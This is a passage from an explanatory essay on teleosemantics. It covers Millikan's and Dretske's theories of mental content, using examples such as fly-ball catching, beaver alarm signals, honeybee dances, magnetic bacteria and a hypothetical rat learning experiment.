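# Teleosemantics and behaviour the agent does not consciously represent

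## What teleosemantics tries to explain

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that try to explain how a state inside an organism can be about something, as a belief that spring is coming is about spring. In all of them, what a state is about depends on what evolution or learning selected the state, or the systems that make and use it, to do. The name joins teleology, the study of purposes, to semantics, the study of meaning. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske published the first developed versions in the 1980s.

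Most of these theorists want an account that fits the natural sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), that means treating neither "aboutness" nor consciousness as a basic ingredient of the world. A state with the right sort of history can then be about something whether or not anyone is aware of the state. The theory could therefore explain what people and animals do without knowing what guides them. Philosophers have recently asked whether it also applies to trained AI systems, which are also products of a selection process and sometimes do things their developers did not intend.

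### A cue that catchers cannot report

A fielder can run forward or back to catch a high ball without working out where it will land. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, give the explanation that most research on such catches supports. As she watches the ball, her line of sight makes an angle with the ground. If the ball is on course to hit her in the eye, that angle rises for the whole flight, but ever more slowly, even while the ball is falling. If the ball is going to land short, the angle at some point starts to drop. If it is going over her head, the angle rises faster and faster. Catchers adjust their running speed so that the angle keeps rising at a decreasing rate, which they can do by keeping its tangent rising at a constant rate. This brings them to the ball at the moment it arrives.

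Hardly anyone can explain how they use the angle of their gaze to catch a ball. Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games how they decide which way to run. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics student who was reasoning from first principles and got its use wrong. The others cited "experience" or said they watched for the top of the ball's flight, which someone standing under the ball cannot see. In a second experiment, the researchers explained the angle to 24 students and asked how it would change for various throws. The students' answers scored an average of 28 per cent for a ball caught at eye level and up to 98 per cent for other throws, but they were equally confident throughout. Nine more people then caught real balls while attending to their own gaze, and straight afterwards chose a description of how it had moved. Only one chose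 correctly. Two chose a description in which their gaze dropped sharply at the end, although film showed that it had risen.

Nine people is a small group, and there is some dispute about the cue. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, lists several rival rules for catching fly balls, along with a model that treats the catch as an optimal control problem. Reed and colleagues reply that any cue that fits the data must rise and fall with the angle of gaze, so a person who consciously knew the cue could work out the angle from it. Their reply depends on people drawing that inference when asked. Still, the confident wrong answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that catchers know what they are doing but are too unsure to say it.

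So some state in the fielder's nervous system varies with the angle and sets her speed. What makes that state about the angle, if it is? We can't settle this by asking her, since she would name the top of the flight. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) describes how bats and hawks intercept their prey by a version of the same rule, and we can't ask them at all.

### Content, and room for error

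A state's content is what the state is about. More exactly, it is given by the conditions under which the state is true, accurate or satisfied. The belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny, a desire for chocolate is satisfied if one gets chocolate, and a motor instruction is satisfied if the muscles carry it out correctly. A state misrepresents when the world does not match its content. Many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything. If a state could never be wrong, it is unclear what calling it right would add to saying that it occurred.

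A theory of content has to explain both why a state has any content at all and why it has the particular content it does, two jobs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. A simple causal theory tries to do both, but it leaves no room for error. On this theory, a state means "there is a cat" if and only if the presence of a cat is what always causes it. Joan is usually in a state of this type when she sees a cat, but this time a small fox in bad light causes it. She seems to have made a mistake, but on this theory she hasn't. Because a fox caused the state, it can't mean "there is a cat". The best remaining candidate is "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. The same thing happens with a raccoon or a cushion, since anything that causes the state becomes part of its content, and so every apparent error turns out to be true.

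Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content. Jerry Fodor pressed it in 1987. One way to fix the causal theory is to count only the causes that operate in good situations, but this requires a definition of good situations. Defining them as the situations in which the state is correct would be circular, since correctness is the thing to explain. They also can't be the usual situations, because some representations are mostly false. Beavers, for example, slap the water with their tails to warn one another, and these alarms can be useful even if most are false, as long as diving for cover saves enough lives when the danger is real.

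Teleosemantics replaces the good situations with functions. If learning kept Joan's state in use because it had occurred in the presence of cats and had helped her deal with them, the state has a function concerning cats. Assuming that foxes played no part in that learning, the state that the fox sets off still has its cat content, and it is false. Theorists differ over which functions matter. Dretske looked at what a state has the function of indicating, while Millikan looked at the functions of the systems that produce and consume a representation. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that such theories handle error and unreliable representation better than other naturalistic theories do. He also says they are controversial because they let an organism's past affect the content of its present thoughts.

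### Functions as selected effects

Teleosemantics rests on a notion of function that must not presuppose minds. In ordinary speech, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood is close to saying that hearts are there because they pump blood. Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) develops this idea. It holds that an item has the function of doing something when the item is there because it does that thing, and that thing results from the item's being there. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) ties the analysis to biology. It defines a part's function as whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes, directly or through relatives, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Functions in this sense are selected effects, which other writers call proper functions or etiological functions (from the Greek word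 for cause).

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping. The noise came along with the pumping and, as far as anyone knows, did not help anyone's ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function. The noise is a by-product, even though doctors find it useful, because that usefulness is not why hearts exist.

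A part can have a function it is unable to perform. A heart in fibrillation moves almost no blood, but its function is still to pump, which is why we call it a failing heart. It has that function because of what past hearts did, regardless of what it can do now. Millikan (1989) makes this point central to *In Defense of Proper Functions*, arguing that non-historical accounts deal badly with items that cannot perform their functions. On the best-known rival account, which goes back to a 1975 paper by Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the larger system one is analysing. Neander and others object that this account cannot adequately describe malfunction. Some of its defenders agree but deny that biology needs the notion, while others explain malfunction in terms of what is statistically unusual.

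Teleosemantics tries to explain misrepresentation in the same way as a heart's failure to pump. A state can have the job of matching the world in a certain way and fail to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody in the debate needs terms like "job" and "supposed to" to be moral. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump describes its past and doesn't imply that anyone should do anything.

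One objection to the historical definition is that William Harvey identified what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, long before Darwin, so he can hardly have meant anything about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is giving a theoretical definition of "function", as a chemist does in defining water by its molecules, rather than analysing what people mean by the word. Neander thinks this concedes too much. She argues that conceptual analysis still has an important role in the philosophy of science and that biology requires a historical notion of function. In 1976 Christopher Boorse posed a harder case, in which the entire lion species comes into existence one day by accident. The lions' hearts pump, but on the selected-effect view they have no function. Teleosemantic theories similarly imply that on the first day the lions' inner states are about nothing. Many people find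 that incredible. Defenders accept it for the sake of an account of error, and point out that it would apply less over time as the lions started to learn.

An account of function based on past selection must specify how far back the relevant history goes. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that natural selection once shaped for flight, but no one would say that flippers are for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed, in 1993 and 1994, that only recent selection counts, including selection that maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations.

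The selection does not have to be natural selection. Papineau in 1984 and Dretske in 1986 both appealed to individual learning, in which an animal keeps doing what has worked. Millikan allowed for cultural copying, in which people pass on a practice because of what it achieves. Justin Garson has argued for including selection among connections in the brain, where some persist and others disappear, though none makes copies of itself. The kind of selection matters in the fielder's case. Gigerenzer holds that the rule she follows evolved for catching prey. If so, catching cricket balls is a new use that evolution did not select for. But children also learn to catch by watching what people throw at them and trying to get hold of it, and catching balls is the function the skill acquires through that learning. The rule has a cultural history as well. During the Second World War, a Royal Air Force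 commander showed that he could guide fighters to bombers by eye more successfully than his staff could by calculation, and the air force then taught its controllers to hold a constant angle of approach. Because one behaviour can be a by-product of one selection process and the selected effect of another, anyone who attributes a function to it has to specify which process they mean.

Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, credits the French philosopher Edmond Goblot with stating the selected-effect theory at the start of the twentieth century. Goblot counted intelligent design as a form of selection, along with natural selection. This is reasonable for tools, since a trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers meant it for that. But it causes a problem for a theory of content. A designer's intention already has content, so a theory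 that explains all content by functions cannot explain those functions by intentions.

### What "not consciously represented" can mean

The word "conscious" has two senses here, which Ned Block separated in the 1990s. A state is access conscious if its content is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee or has a headache. The catching experiments concern access, since they show that the catcher cannot report the cue but leave open what she feels. She may well feel something, because according to Reed and colleagues a practised catcher gets an immediate sense that she should run forward or back. She also knows that she is trying to catch the ball, but she lacks access to the information that guides her.

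Saying that an agent "did not consciously represent" what it was doing can describe any of four situations, which need different explanations.

The fielder, for example, has a state that has content but is not accessible to her. The state tracks the angle and guides her correctly, but she cannot report it.

In other cases, the behaviour has a purpose that no state of the agent represents. When a ball comes very close to the face, something in the nervous system registers a looming object and the eyelids shut. The purpose of the blink is to protect the eye, but nothing in the person has to represent that purpose, consciously or otherwise, for the blink to serve it. The history of the reflex is enough to explain why it exists, so it would be a mistake to look for a hidden goal.

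A state may also misrepresent, so that the behaviour misfires. A beaver slaps the water when there is no danger, and the beavers nearby dive and waste their energy. Each part of the system is doing what it normally does, and the dive makes sense given what the signal means. The signal is false. (Millikan's theory covers signals between animals and states inside one animal in the same way.)

Lastly, the behaviour may be a by-product, like the thud of the fielder's feet as she runs, or a malfunction, like a tremor in her hand after damage to the motor system. Neither has a content that would explain it, so the explanation has to come from anatomy and mechanics.

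These can be hard for an observer to tell apart. A person who flinches, misses the ball and cannot say why might be an example of any of them.

"Unintended" is also ambiguous about who did not intend the behaviour. The fielder intends to catch the ball, but she does not intend to keep the tangent of an angle rising at a constant rate, although she does it. Only her intentions matter here, since evolution has none. When somebody has built or trained the agent, that person's intentions matter too. The Sidewinder missile intends nothing, but it holds a constant angle to its target because engineers built it to. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it comes back on command may start running off so that someone will call it. The dog arguably intends this, although its owner did not.

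A small neural network that McLeod and a colleague built in 2003 falls awkwardly between these. Reed and colleagues report that the network received the changing angle of gaze to a ball and put out an acceleration, forwards or backwards. The modellers made many variants, kept those that got closest to the ball, mixed their structures at random, and repeated the process. After about 50 rounds, the surviving networks arrived at the same time as the ball by following the rule that people use, which is to keep the angle rising at a decreasing rate. This shows that selection can produce the rule without anyone writing it in, but not that selection would choose that cue over others, since the angle was the only information the modellers supplied. The modellers intended a network that reaches the ball but didn't specify how it should get there. The rule still has a selected-effect function, because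 the successful variants followed it.

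## Millikan's theory of content, 1984 to 1989

The rule that the catching network follows has a function, but that isn't enough to make it about anything, since a heart has a function and represents nothing. Millikan explained what else is needed in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and gave a shorter version of her theory in *Biosemantics* (1989), whose title philosophers often use as the theory's name. In outline, a state has content when one mechanism makes it for another to use. Its content is the condition that had to hold for the using mechanism to succeed on the past occasions that explain why such mechanisms still exist.

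### From past successes to content

The theory starts with two systems that natural selection or learning has shaped to work together: a producer, which makes a representation, and a consumer, which acts on it. When a beaver slaps the water, it is the producer, and the beavers that hear the slap and dive are the consumers. Within a single animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system.

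The next step is to identify the consumer's selected-effect function, which for the beavers is getting away from danger. One then asks why diving got beavers away from danger on the past occasions when it did. Part of the explanation is that there was danger nearby when the splash came. That correspondence between splash and danger gives the splash its content, which is that there is danger here now.

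Such an explanation has to mention certain conditions, which Millikan calls Normal, with a capital letter to distinguish them from usual ones. The presence of an ovum is a Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function, although hardly any sperm meet one. Some successes also fall outside the Normal explanation. A bee that follows a mistaken dance may come across different flowers on the way. It gets food, but not in the way that following dances fed its ancestors, so the find doesn't affect what the dance represents.

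One of Millikan's arguments for giving the consumer so much weight concerns beliefs that are true by accident. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford report it in *Introduction* (2013), the opening chapter of a volume on her work. Suppose someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. Her belief carries no information about where he is, but if she goes next door to talk to him, she will find him. The systems that use the belief do just as well as if she had seen him go in. Millikan concludes that selection favours producers for making true representations, rather than for making them in some particular way. Neander disagrees, at least about the senses, which she thinks have the function of producing states that carry information.

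In the fielder's case, the consumer of the state that sets her speed is whatever controls her running, and its function is to get her to the ball. When running back worked in the past, it worked because the ball was on its way over her head. On Millikan's account, then, the state that sends her back is about the ball's course, and the angle is only what the producer uses to detect that course. A theorist who gives more weight to the producer might say that the state is about the angle. Philosophers have long disputed the same choice in the case of a frog snapping at flies.

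### Signals that are mostly false

A representation can be false most of the time and keep its content, because only the successes explain why the consumer exists. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, compares this to the blink reflex, which still has the function of keeping things out of the eye even if most blinks keep nothing out.

Suppose that a dive uses one unit of a beaver's energy and that diving from a real predator is worth 200 units. Diving at every splash then brings a net gain as long as more than one splash in 200 comes with danger. If one in 50 does, 98 per cent of splashes are false alarms, but over 50 splashes a beaver that always dives uses 50 units and gains 200, so natural selection will favour beavers that dive.

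The 49 false alarms do not change what the splash means. In those cases the beavers gained nothing by diving because there was no danger, so those dives don't help explain why beavers still respond to splashes. Suppose most of the 49 followed the noise of a falling branch. If a signal's content were its most common cause, these splashes would correctly signal branches, but on Millikan's theory they falsely signal danger.

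How much error a system can tolerate depends on how much harm the errors do and on the kind of selection that maintains the system. If fewer than one splash in 200 coincided with danger, beavers that ignored splashes would do better, and the response would tend to disappear. Language can probably tolerate much less error. Millikan points out that nobody could learn to understand a language if too many of the sentences she heard were false.

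### The mapping rule

The splash a beaver makes with its tail represents danger at the time and place of the splash. If the beaver had slapped its tail an hour later at the other end of the pond, the splash would have represented danger there and then. So there is a family of possible splashes, a matching family of possible dangers, and a rule that pairs them. Millikan thinks every representation belongs to a family like this, and she calls the rule a mapping rule.

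We can state the condition for descriptive representations more formally. Let R be a family of representations, S a family of states of affairs, and m a rule that pairs each representation r in R with a state of affairs m(r) in S. Then r has the content m(r) if:

1. selection or learning has shaped a producer, which makes members of R, and a consumer, which acts on them, to work together;
2. the consumer has a function F;
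3. the explanation of how past consumers performed F, on the occasions that account for there being such consumers now, has to mention that the representations they acted on matched the world according to m;
4. changes to the representations correspond to changes in what they represent, so that for each relevant transformation T of members of R there is a transformation T′ of members of S with m(T(r)) = T′(m(r)).

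An occurrence of r is true if m(r) obtains and false if it doesn't. Condition 3 concerns only past consumers, so r can occur today without m(r) obtaining, which makes misrepresentation possible.

Millikan's favourite example is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the comb, waggling as she runs in a straight line. The angle between that line and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the food, as seen from the hive. The length of the run corresponds to the distance to the food. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, uses a simplified rule in which the distance in metres is 300 divided by the number of waggles. He invented this rule for the sake of argument. Real bees make longer runs for food that is further away, but the derivation would work the same way with measured values.

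By the rule, a dance of three waggles at 84 degrees to the right of the vertical corresponds to nectar 84 degrees to the right of the sun, at a distance of 300 ÷ 3 = 100 metres. If the sun is due south, at a compass bearing of 180 degrees, the nectar is at 180 + 84 = 264 degrees, slightly south of due west. If the bee dances another 10 degrees from the vertical, the bearing becomes 274 degrees, slightly north of due west, and the distance is still 100 metres. If the bee instead keeps to the original angle and adds a fourth waggle, the bearing is still 264 degrees, but the distance is 75 metres. The bearing also depends on the time of the dance. When the sun has moved round to due west, the original dance corresponds to nectar at 270 + 84 = 354 degrees, almost due north.

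Here the T of condition 4 is turning the dance by 10 degrees, and T′ is turning the direction of the nectar by 10 degrees. Turning the dance and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then turning the direction.

Millikan describes this correspondence as an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing that preserves structure, and has sometimes written as if it were the basic relation between a representation and what it represents. Critics such as Godfrey-Smith object that isomorphisms are too easy to find. Any two sets of the same size can be paired off in many ways, and for any pairing and any transformation of one set, some transformation of the other will correspond to it. Shea agrees about the mathematics but thinks that the objection misses the theory. Condition 4 excludes almost nothing, but it doesn't have to, because condition 3 picks out the right pairing. He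 compares his rule with an arbitrary list:

| Waggles | Distance by the rule | Distance by the arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

If the watching bees had always flown the distances in the right-hand column, and the dancers' waggles had coincided with nectar at those distances often enough to be worth acting on, that column would give the content of the dances. Which column gives the content depends on how the consumers, here the watching bees, behaved when they succeeded.

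The two columns also differ in that the rule covers a dance of six waggles, while the list has no sixth entry. Under the rule, that dance would represent nectar at 50 metres even if no bee had ever danced it. Vervet monkeys have a real system that resembles the list. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and these three calls don't determine what a fourth would represent. Withrington reports in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that when experimenters played recordings of the calls, the monkeys ran into trees for the leopard call, looked up and took cover for the eagle call, and looked down for the snake call.

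Shea concludes that a system can represent new things only if its rules are systematic. Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan largely accepted his criticism, saying that by "isomorphism" she had meant a correspondence between natural relations. But she argued that even an arbitrary list allows new representations, by substitution. The vervets' calls seem to partly support her, since a leopard call from a tree where no monkey has called before still represents a leopard near that tree. But the vervets' list has no call for a new kind of predator, which supports Shea.

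The bee example simplifies how bees use the dance. *How Animals Communicate* points out that bees use the same dance for pollen, water and the plant resin they use to repair the comb. Scouts from a swarm that has left its old home also dance to direct the others to cavities where the colony might live. So either the dance represents something more general than nectar, such as the location of something the colony needs, or the situation in which the bee dances is part of the representation, just as the time of the dance is. The theory allows both answers, and choosing between them would require looking more closely at what the watching bees respond to.

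### Oxygen and other background conditions

Condition 3 seems to include too much in a signal's content. A beaver needs oxygen to escape, so oxygen was present whenever diving saved one, and an explanation of those successes could mention it. The splash might then mean that there is danger and enough oxygen.

Ryder and colleagues answer with the mapping rule. The time and place of splashes vary with the time and place of danger, but not with anything to do with oxygen. Several interpreters cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give a similar reply. They count a condition as part of the content only if it is specific to the representation, meaning that when the representation is absent, the consumer doesn't need the condition and it doesn't Normally obtain. Oxygen and gravity are present whether or not a beaver slaps the water. Withrington finds another answer in the 1984 book,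 where the conditions that matter are those in the least detailed Normal explanation. A fuller explanation would also list the background conditions, but the signal doesn't represent them.

These replies deal with oxygen, but they have more trouble with a background condition that comes and goes with the signal. Bees don't forage in heavy rain, so a bee that follows a dance needs reasonable weather, and there is less dancing when the weather is bad. Good weather therefore comes close to passing the test of being specific to the dance. The weather doesn't vary with the angle or length of the run, but neither does the fact that what lies at the end of the flight is nectar, and the dance is supposed to represent that fact. The appeal to the least detailed explanation probably keeps the weather out of the dance's content, since "they found nectar because there was nectar where they went" is a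 good explanation without it. But someone still has to judge how much detail an explanation can lose before it stops explaining, and different judgements could give different contents.

### New states and derived functions

A theory that bases content on history might seem unable to explain thoughts about new things. In *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, Polo Camacho and Symons raise the problem that people can think about toasters and smartphones, which played no part in human evolution. Learning deals with part of this problem, since an ability to recognise toasters can have a history that began last year. But people also form beliefs that nobody has had before, and these have no history of their own.

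Millikan's solution is that a thing can get its function from whatever made it. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism whose function is to match the animal's colour to its surroundings, which hides it from predators. When the chameleon sits on an unusual carpet, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. That pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism hides the animal by producing such patterns. Millikan calls this a derived function. If the mechanism goes wrong and produces a pattern that stands out against the carpet, the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, even though it can't do so.

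The same reasoning applies to bee dances. Even if no ancestral bee ever happened to dance at 84 degrees, a dance at that angle has the derived function of sending bees off at 84 degrees from the sun, because the mechanism that produces dances has the function of sending bees off in whatever direction matches the angle. Shea adds that there may have been successful dances at 84 degrees and successful dances for nectar at 300 metres, but none that combined the two. A dance that combined them would still have a content.

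Millikan extends this to human thought. When someone believes that persimmons cure mumps, or wants to climb Mount Everest backwards, that inner state has a derived function, because mechanisms with a general function of making useful beliefs and desires produced it in response to the person's circumstances. This is the most ambitious part of the theory, and its mechanisms are the least worked out. We can state how the chameleon's colour and the bee's dance vary with their circumstances, but nobody has given a comparable rule for the mechanisms that produce human beliefs.

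Millikan also uses derived functions to explain tools, and so to address the worry that a theory of content can't rest on what people intend. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that someone uses to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood. The screwdriver gets the function of driving that screw from the user's intention. For Millikan, this isn't circular, because the intention gets its own content from the mechanisms that make and use intentions. Tracing these functions back to their sources should eventually lead to a process of selection that nobody intended.

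### States that both describe and direct

Millikan thinks the content of the splash and the dance includes the behaviour they produce as well as how things are. The splash makes beavers dive, and the dance sends bees to the flowers.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls a representation directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents, as a desire or a command does. Its content is whatever it has the function of bringing about, even if it rarely or never succeeds. Someone can therefore desire to square the circle, although this is impossible.

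Some representations are descriptive and directive at once. Millikan named them pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. Her simplest example is a hen's call to her chicks when she finds food. The function of the call is to bring the chicks to the food, so its directive content is roughly "come here and eat". The call only benefits the chicks if there is food, so its descriptive content is roughly "here is food now".

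Millikan regards such states as more primitive than beliefs and desires. A belief that there is food over there leads to action only if the animal also has a desire to eat and some way of combining the two. She assumes that a chick needs none of this, because the call directly causes it to run over. A chick without beliefs or desires could therefore still respond to a representation with truth conditions. The assumption is plausible, but Millikan offers no experiment to support it.

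Millikan acknowledges that the bee dance is less straightforward. She cites evidence that a bee has something like a map of its surroundings, on which it marks the place that the dance represents. If the bee has learned from experience that a large body of water is there, it ignores the dance, so the dance doesn't automatically send bees to the place. Millikan still counts the dance as both descriptive and directive, because she assumes that bees use a nectar mark on the map only to fly there. If they also used these marks for something else, such as planning routes between places, the marks would be closer to plain descriptions.

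Millikan suspects that people have states of this kind too. An intention guides what a person does and also represents what they are going to do, so that they can plan around it. Storing the same information twice would be wasteful, so a single state may do both. More speculatively, she suggests that people grasp many social norms this way. A child who hears "we don't eat peas with our fingers" learns in one step what people do and what to do, and may go on to follow the norm without ever treating it as a reason or deciding to comply.

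### Where awareness could have come in

The producer, consumer and mapping rule in Millikan's theory are counterparts to the speaker, hearer and word meanings in a conversation, but none of them involves awareness. In a conversation, the speaker seems to be aware of what she wants to get across, the hearer of what she means, and both of roughly what the words mean. In Millikan's theory, the producer has to make the representation, but it needn't grasp what the representation is for. The consumer has to respond in a way that helped its predecessors when the correspondence held. The mapping rule has to figure in an explanation of their success, but only the person giving the explanation needs to know the rule.

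Requiring the consumer of a representation to be aware of what it means leads to a regress. The requirement is probably most tempting for the consumer because a map seems to mean something only to someone who can read it. But reading a map involves having thoughts about what its marks stand for, so if every inner state needed such a reader, the reader's own thoughts would need another reader, and so on without end. According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan accepts Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that our mental representations need no reader at all. Some research on rat navigation that Godfrey-Smith discusses suggests that rats' brains contain no map-reader distinct from the map. Millikan replies that producers and consumers can share parts, and that one mechanism can do both jobs at once. This makes the theory easier to apply to real brains, but it also makes the claim that a brain contains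 producers and consumers harder to test.

The theory also applies to conscious states. Millikan's example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. Someone with this belief can state it and reason from it, perhaps concluding that Susan has returned the umbrella. The belief is about the umbrella because it helps the person stay dry, in the way that beliefs have historically helped people, only if the umbrella is there. In her other 1989 paper, *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan claims that conscious purposes and intentions have functions that coincide with their conscious contents. A conscious intention to catch a ball, then, has the function of getting the person to catch it. Being conscious of the intention is not part of what gives it that content.

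On this theory, the state that guides the fielder can have content even though she can't report it. But this follows from a definition of content that leaves out awareness, so it isn't evidence that awareness is unnecessary for content. A philosopher who thinks only conscious beings can represent anything could accept everything Millikan says about the history of bees and still deny that their dances are about nectar.

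## Dretske on learned content and the causes of behaviour, 1986 to 1988

On Millikan's theory, a beaver's splash can mean danger even if hardly any splashes coincide with danger. Fred Dretske built his theory on indication, a much stricter relation in which one state occurs only if another obtains. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he tried to show that what a state means can help explain what an animal does. He argued that learning can connect an inner state to a movement because of what the state indicates. If Dretske is right, content can explain an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't know about that content.

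### Indication and the function of indicating

In some trees, an unusually wide fifth ring in the trunk shows that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. Dretske calls this relation indication. In the version of his definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state C indicates that a condition F obtains if and only if:

1. F does obtain; and
2. the probability of F, given C and certain fixed background conditions, is 1.

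Dretske includes the background conditions because hardly any signal is reliable in all circumstances. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button only if the wiring is sound. In 1981 he had made the probability depend on what the receiver already knew. He had to give that up, because knowledge has content and a theory that explains content can't presuppose it.

Under clause 1, nothing can indicate something false. If a short circuit rings the bell when nobody is at the door, the bell doesn't indicate that someone is there. "Know" works the same way, because nobody can know that it is raining when it is dry. Representation has to allow for mistakes, so indication can't be representation.

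Indication is also very common. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, point out that if the tree grew in a dry region, its wide ring may also indicate more rain than usual that year. A theory of content has to choose among the things a state indicates.

Dretske's solution to both problems is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. An engineer put it there because its curvature indicates the temperature, so indicating the temperature is its function. If the strip jams, it still has that function but fails to perform it, so it misrepresents the temperature. But the strip gets its function from an engineer's intentions, so Dretske needed an example of a state that gets its function from nature and can still misrepresent.

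### The magnetic bacteria

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align them with the earth's magnetic field. Oxygen harms the ones Dretske discussed. In the northern hemisphere, swimming towards magnetic north takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface instead, where they die.

The magnetosomes have misrepresented where the safe water is if their function is to indicate water without oxygen. But their function may only be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and they still do that correctly when they line up with the field as changed by the bar magnet. The history of selection supports both descriptions. Past magnetosomes led bacteria away from oxygen by lining up with the field, so selection for doing one was also selection for doing the other.

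The biology is more complicated than the example suggests. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reports that researchers have long thought such bacteria use the magnetic field to stay in a middle layer, between the oxygen-rich surface and the oxygen-poor bottom. It also describes a newly discovered species that swims away from the pole that was supposed to attract it. Magnetosomes may therefore not have the function philosophers have assumed. Dretske's problem remains either way, because it arises for any system with only one way of detecting something.

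It wouldn't help either if the bacteria could also detect deep water by its darkness. The state that sends them down might then have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, but its function might equally be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light". Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, because it concerns why a state represents something distant rather than the nearer things that carry information about it. Few people mind if bacteria turn out to represent nothing. But someone who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, not the light it reflects into her eyes. Otherwise she wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

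In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature can have determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same object. A dog might learn to expect food when it sees its bowl, then when it hears a cupboard open, and then when its owner puts on a particular coat. The food stays the same, but the dog can always learn new signs of it, so there is no fixed list of sights and sounds that the dog's inner state could have the function of indicating.

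This may well fail. The list is finite at any moment, so a critic can say that the state has the function of indicating whatever is on the list that day, and that its content changes each time the dog learns something. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning doesn't show that misrepresentation is possible. Requiring learning also seems to exclude too much, since an animal's innate sensory systems could then never misrepresent anything, although they seem to do so.

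By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement on content, though he kept it for content that can explain behaviour.

### Behaviour and its two kinds of cause

Suppose Fred gets up from the sofa and walks into the kitchen. The ordinary explanation is that he wants a drink and thinks there is a beer in the fridge. But his legs move because signals from his nervous system make his muscles contract, and a neuroscientist might one day describe the whole sequence without mentioning beer. Even if Fred's belief is one of the brain states in that sequence, it seems to move his legs by its electrical and chemical properties, and the fact that it is about beer seems to add nothing. Dretske, in a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, calls it the "prevailing wisdom among materialists" that what an event means doesn't help explain what it does.

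Dretske first distinguishes behaviour from movement. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but this isn't something Bonnie does. She does something when the main cause of the movement is inside her. Dretske therefore identifies a piece of behaviour with a process in which an inner state C causes a movement M. The movement is the product of that process. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) rejects most of the theory but thinks Dretske is right to start here, because asking why my arm rose is different from asking why I raised it.

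The next step is to distinguish the triggering cause of such a process from its structuring cause. Lockery and Stich give the example of a friend whose garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The rising temperature bends a strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The temperature is the triggering cause because it sets off the process at that moment. But a visitor who knew all this might still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. Whatever led the owner to connect them is the structuring cause, because it led to the system being set up so that this trigger produces this movement.

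Neuroscience can explain how a light leads a trained rat to press a lever. Dretske thinks meaning helps explain why the rat's inner state leads to pressing rather than to something else, or to nothing. If learning made the connection because the state indicated the light, then the fact that it indicated the light is part of the structuring cause. On his account, this recruitment gives the state the function of indicating the light, and so the state comes to represent it. He counts the state as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one, because he takes beliefs to be inner maps that an animal uses to steer.

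This kind of learning also requires that the animal find something rewarding. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies a pure desire for food with the tendency to connect an inner state to a movement when making that movement in that state brings food. On this view, the rat's desire for food is also part of the structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the lever became the response.

### A rat before, during and after learning

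In a hypothetical example, a rat is in a box with a lever, a light and a fan. The light and the fan are each on for half of the minutes in the day, at random and independently of each other. The rat has an inner state C that occurs whenever the light is on and only then, and another state, D, that occurs whenever the fan is on and only then. The numbers are invented.

Before training, pressing the lever delivers nothing. The rat knocks it down in about one minute out of twenty, whether the light is on or off. C already indicates the light, but this doesn't affect what the rat does, so on Dretske's account C doesn't yet represent the light.

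The experimenter arranges for the lever to deliver food only when the light is on. The rat always gets food when it happens to press the lever while in state C, and never when it presses without being in C. State D doesn't help predict food, because the light is on half the time whether or not the fan is running, so a press has a 50 per cent chance of bringing food either way. Over many presses, reward strengthens the connection from C to pressing but gives D no special influence.

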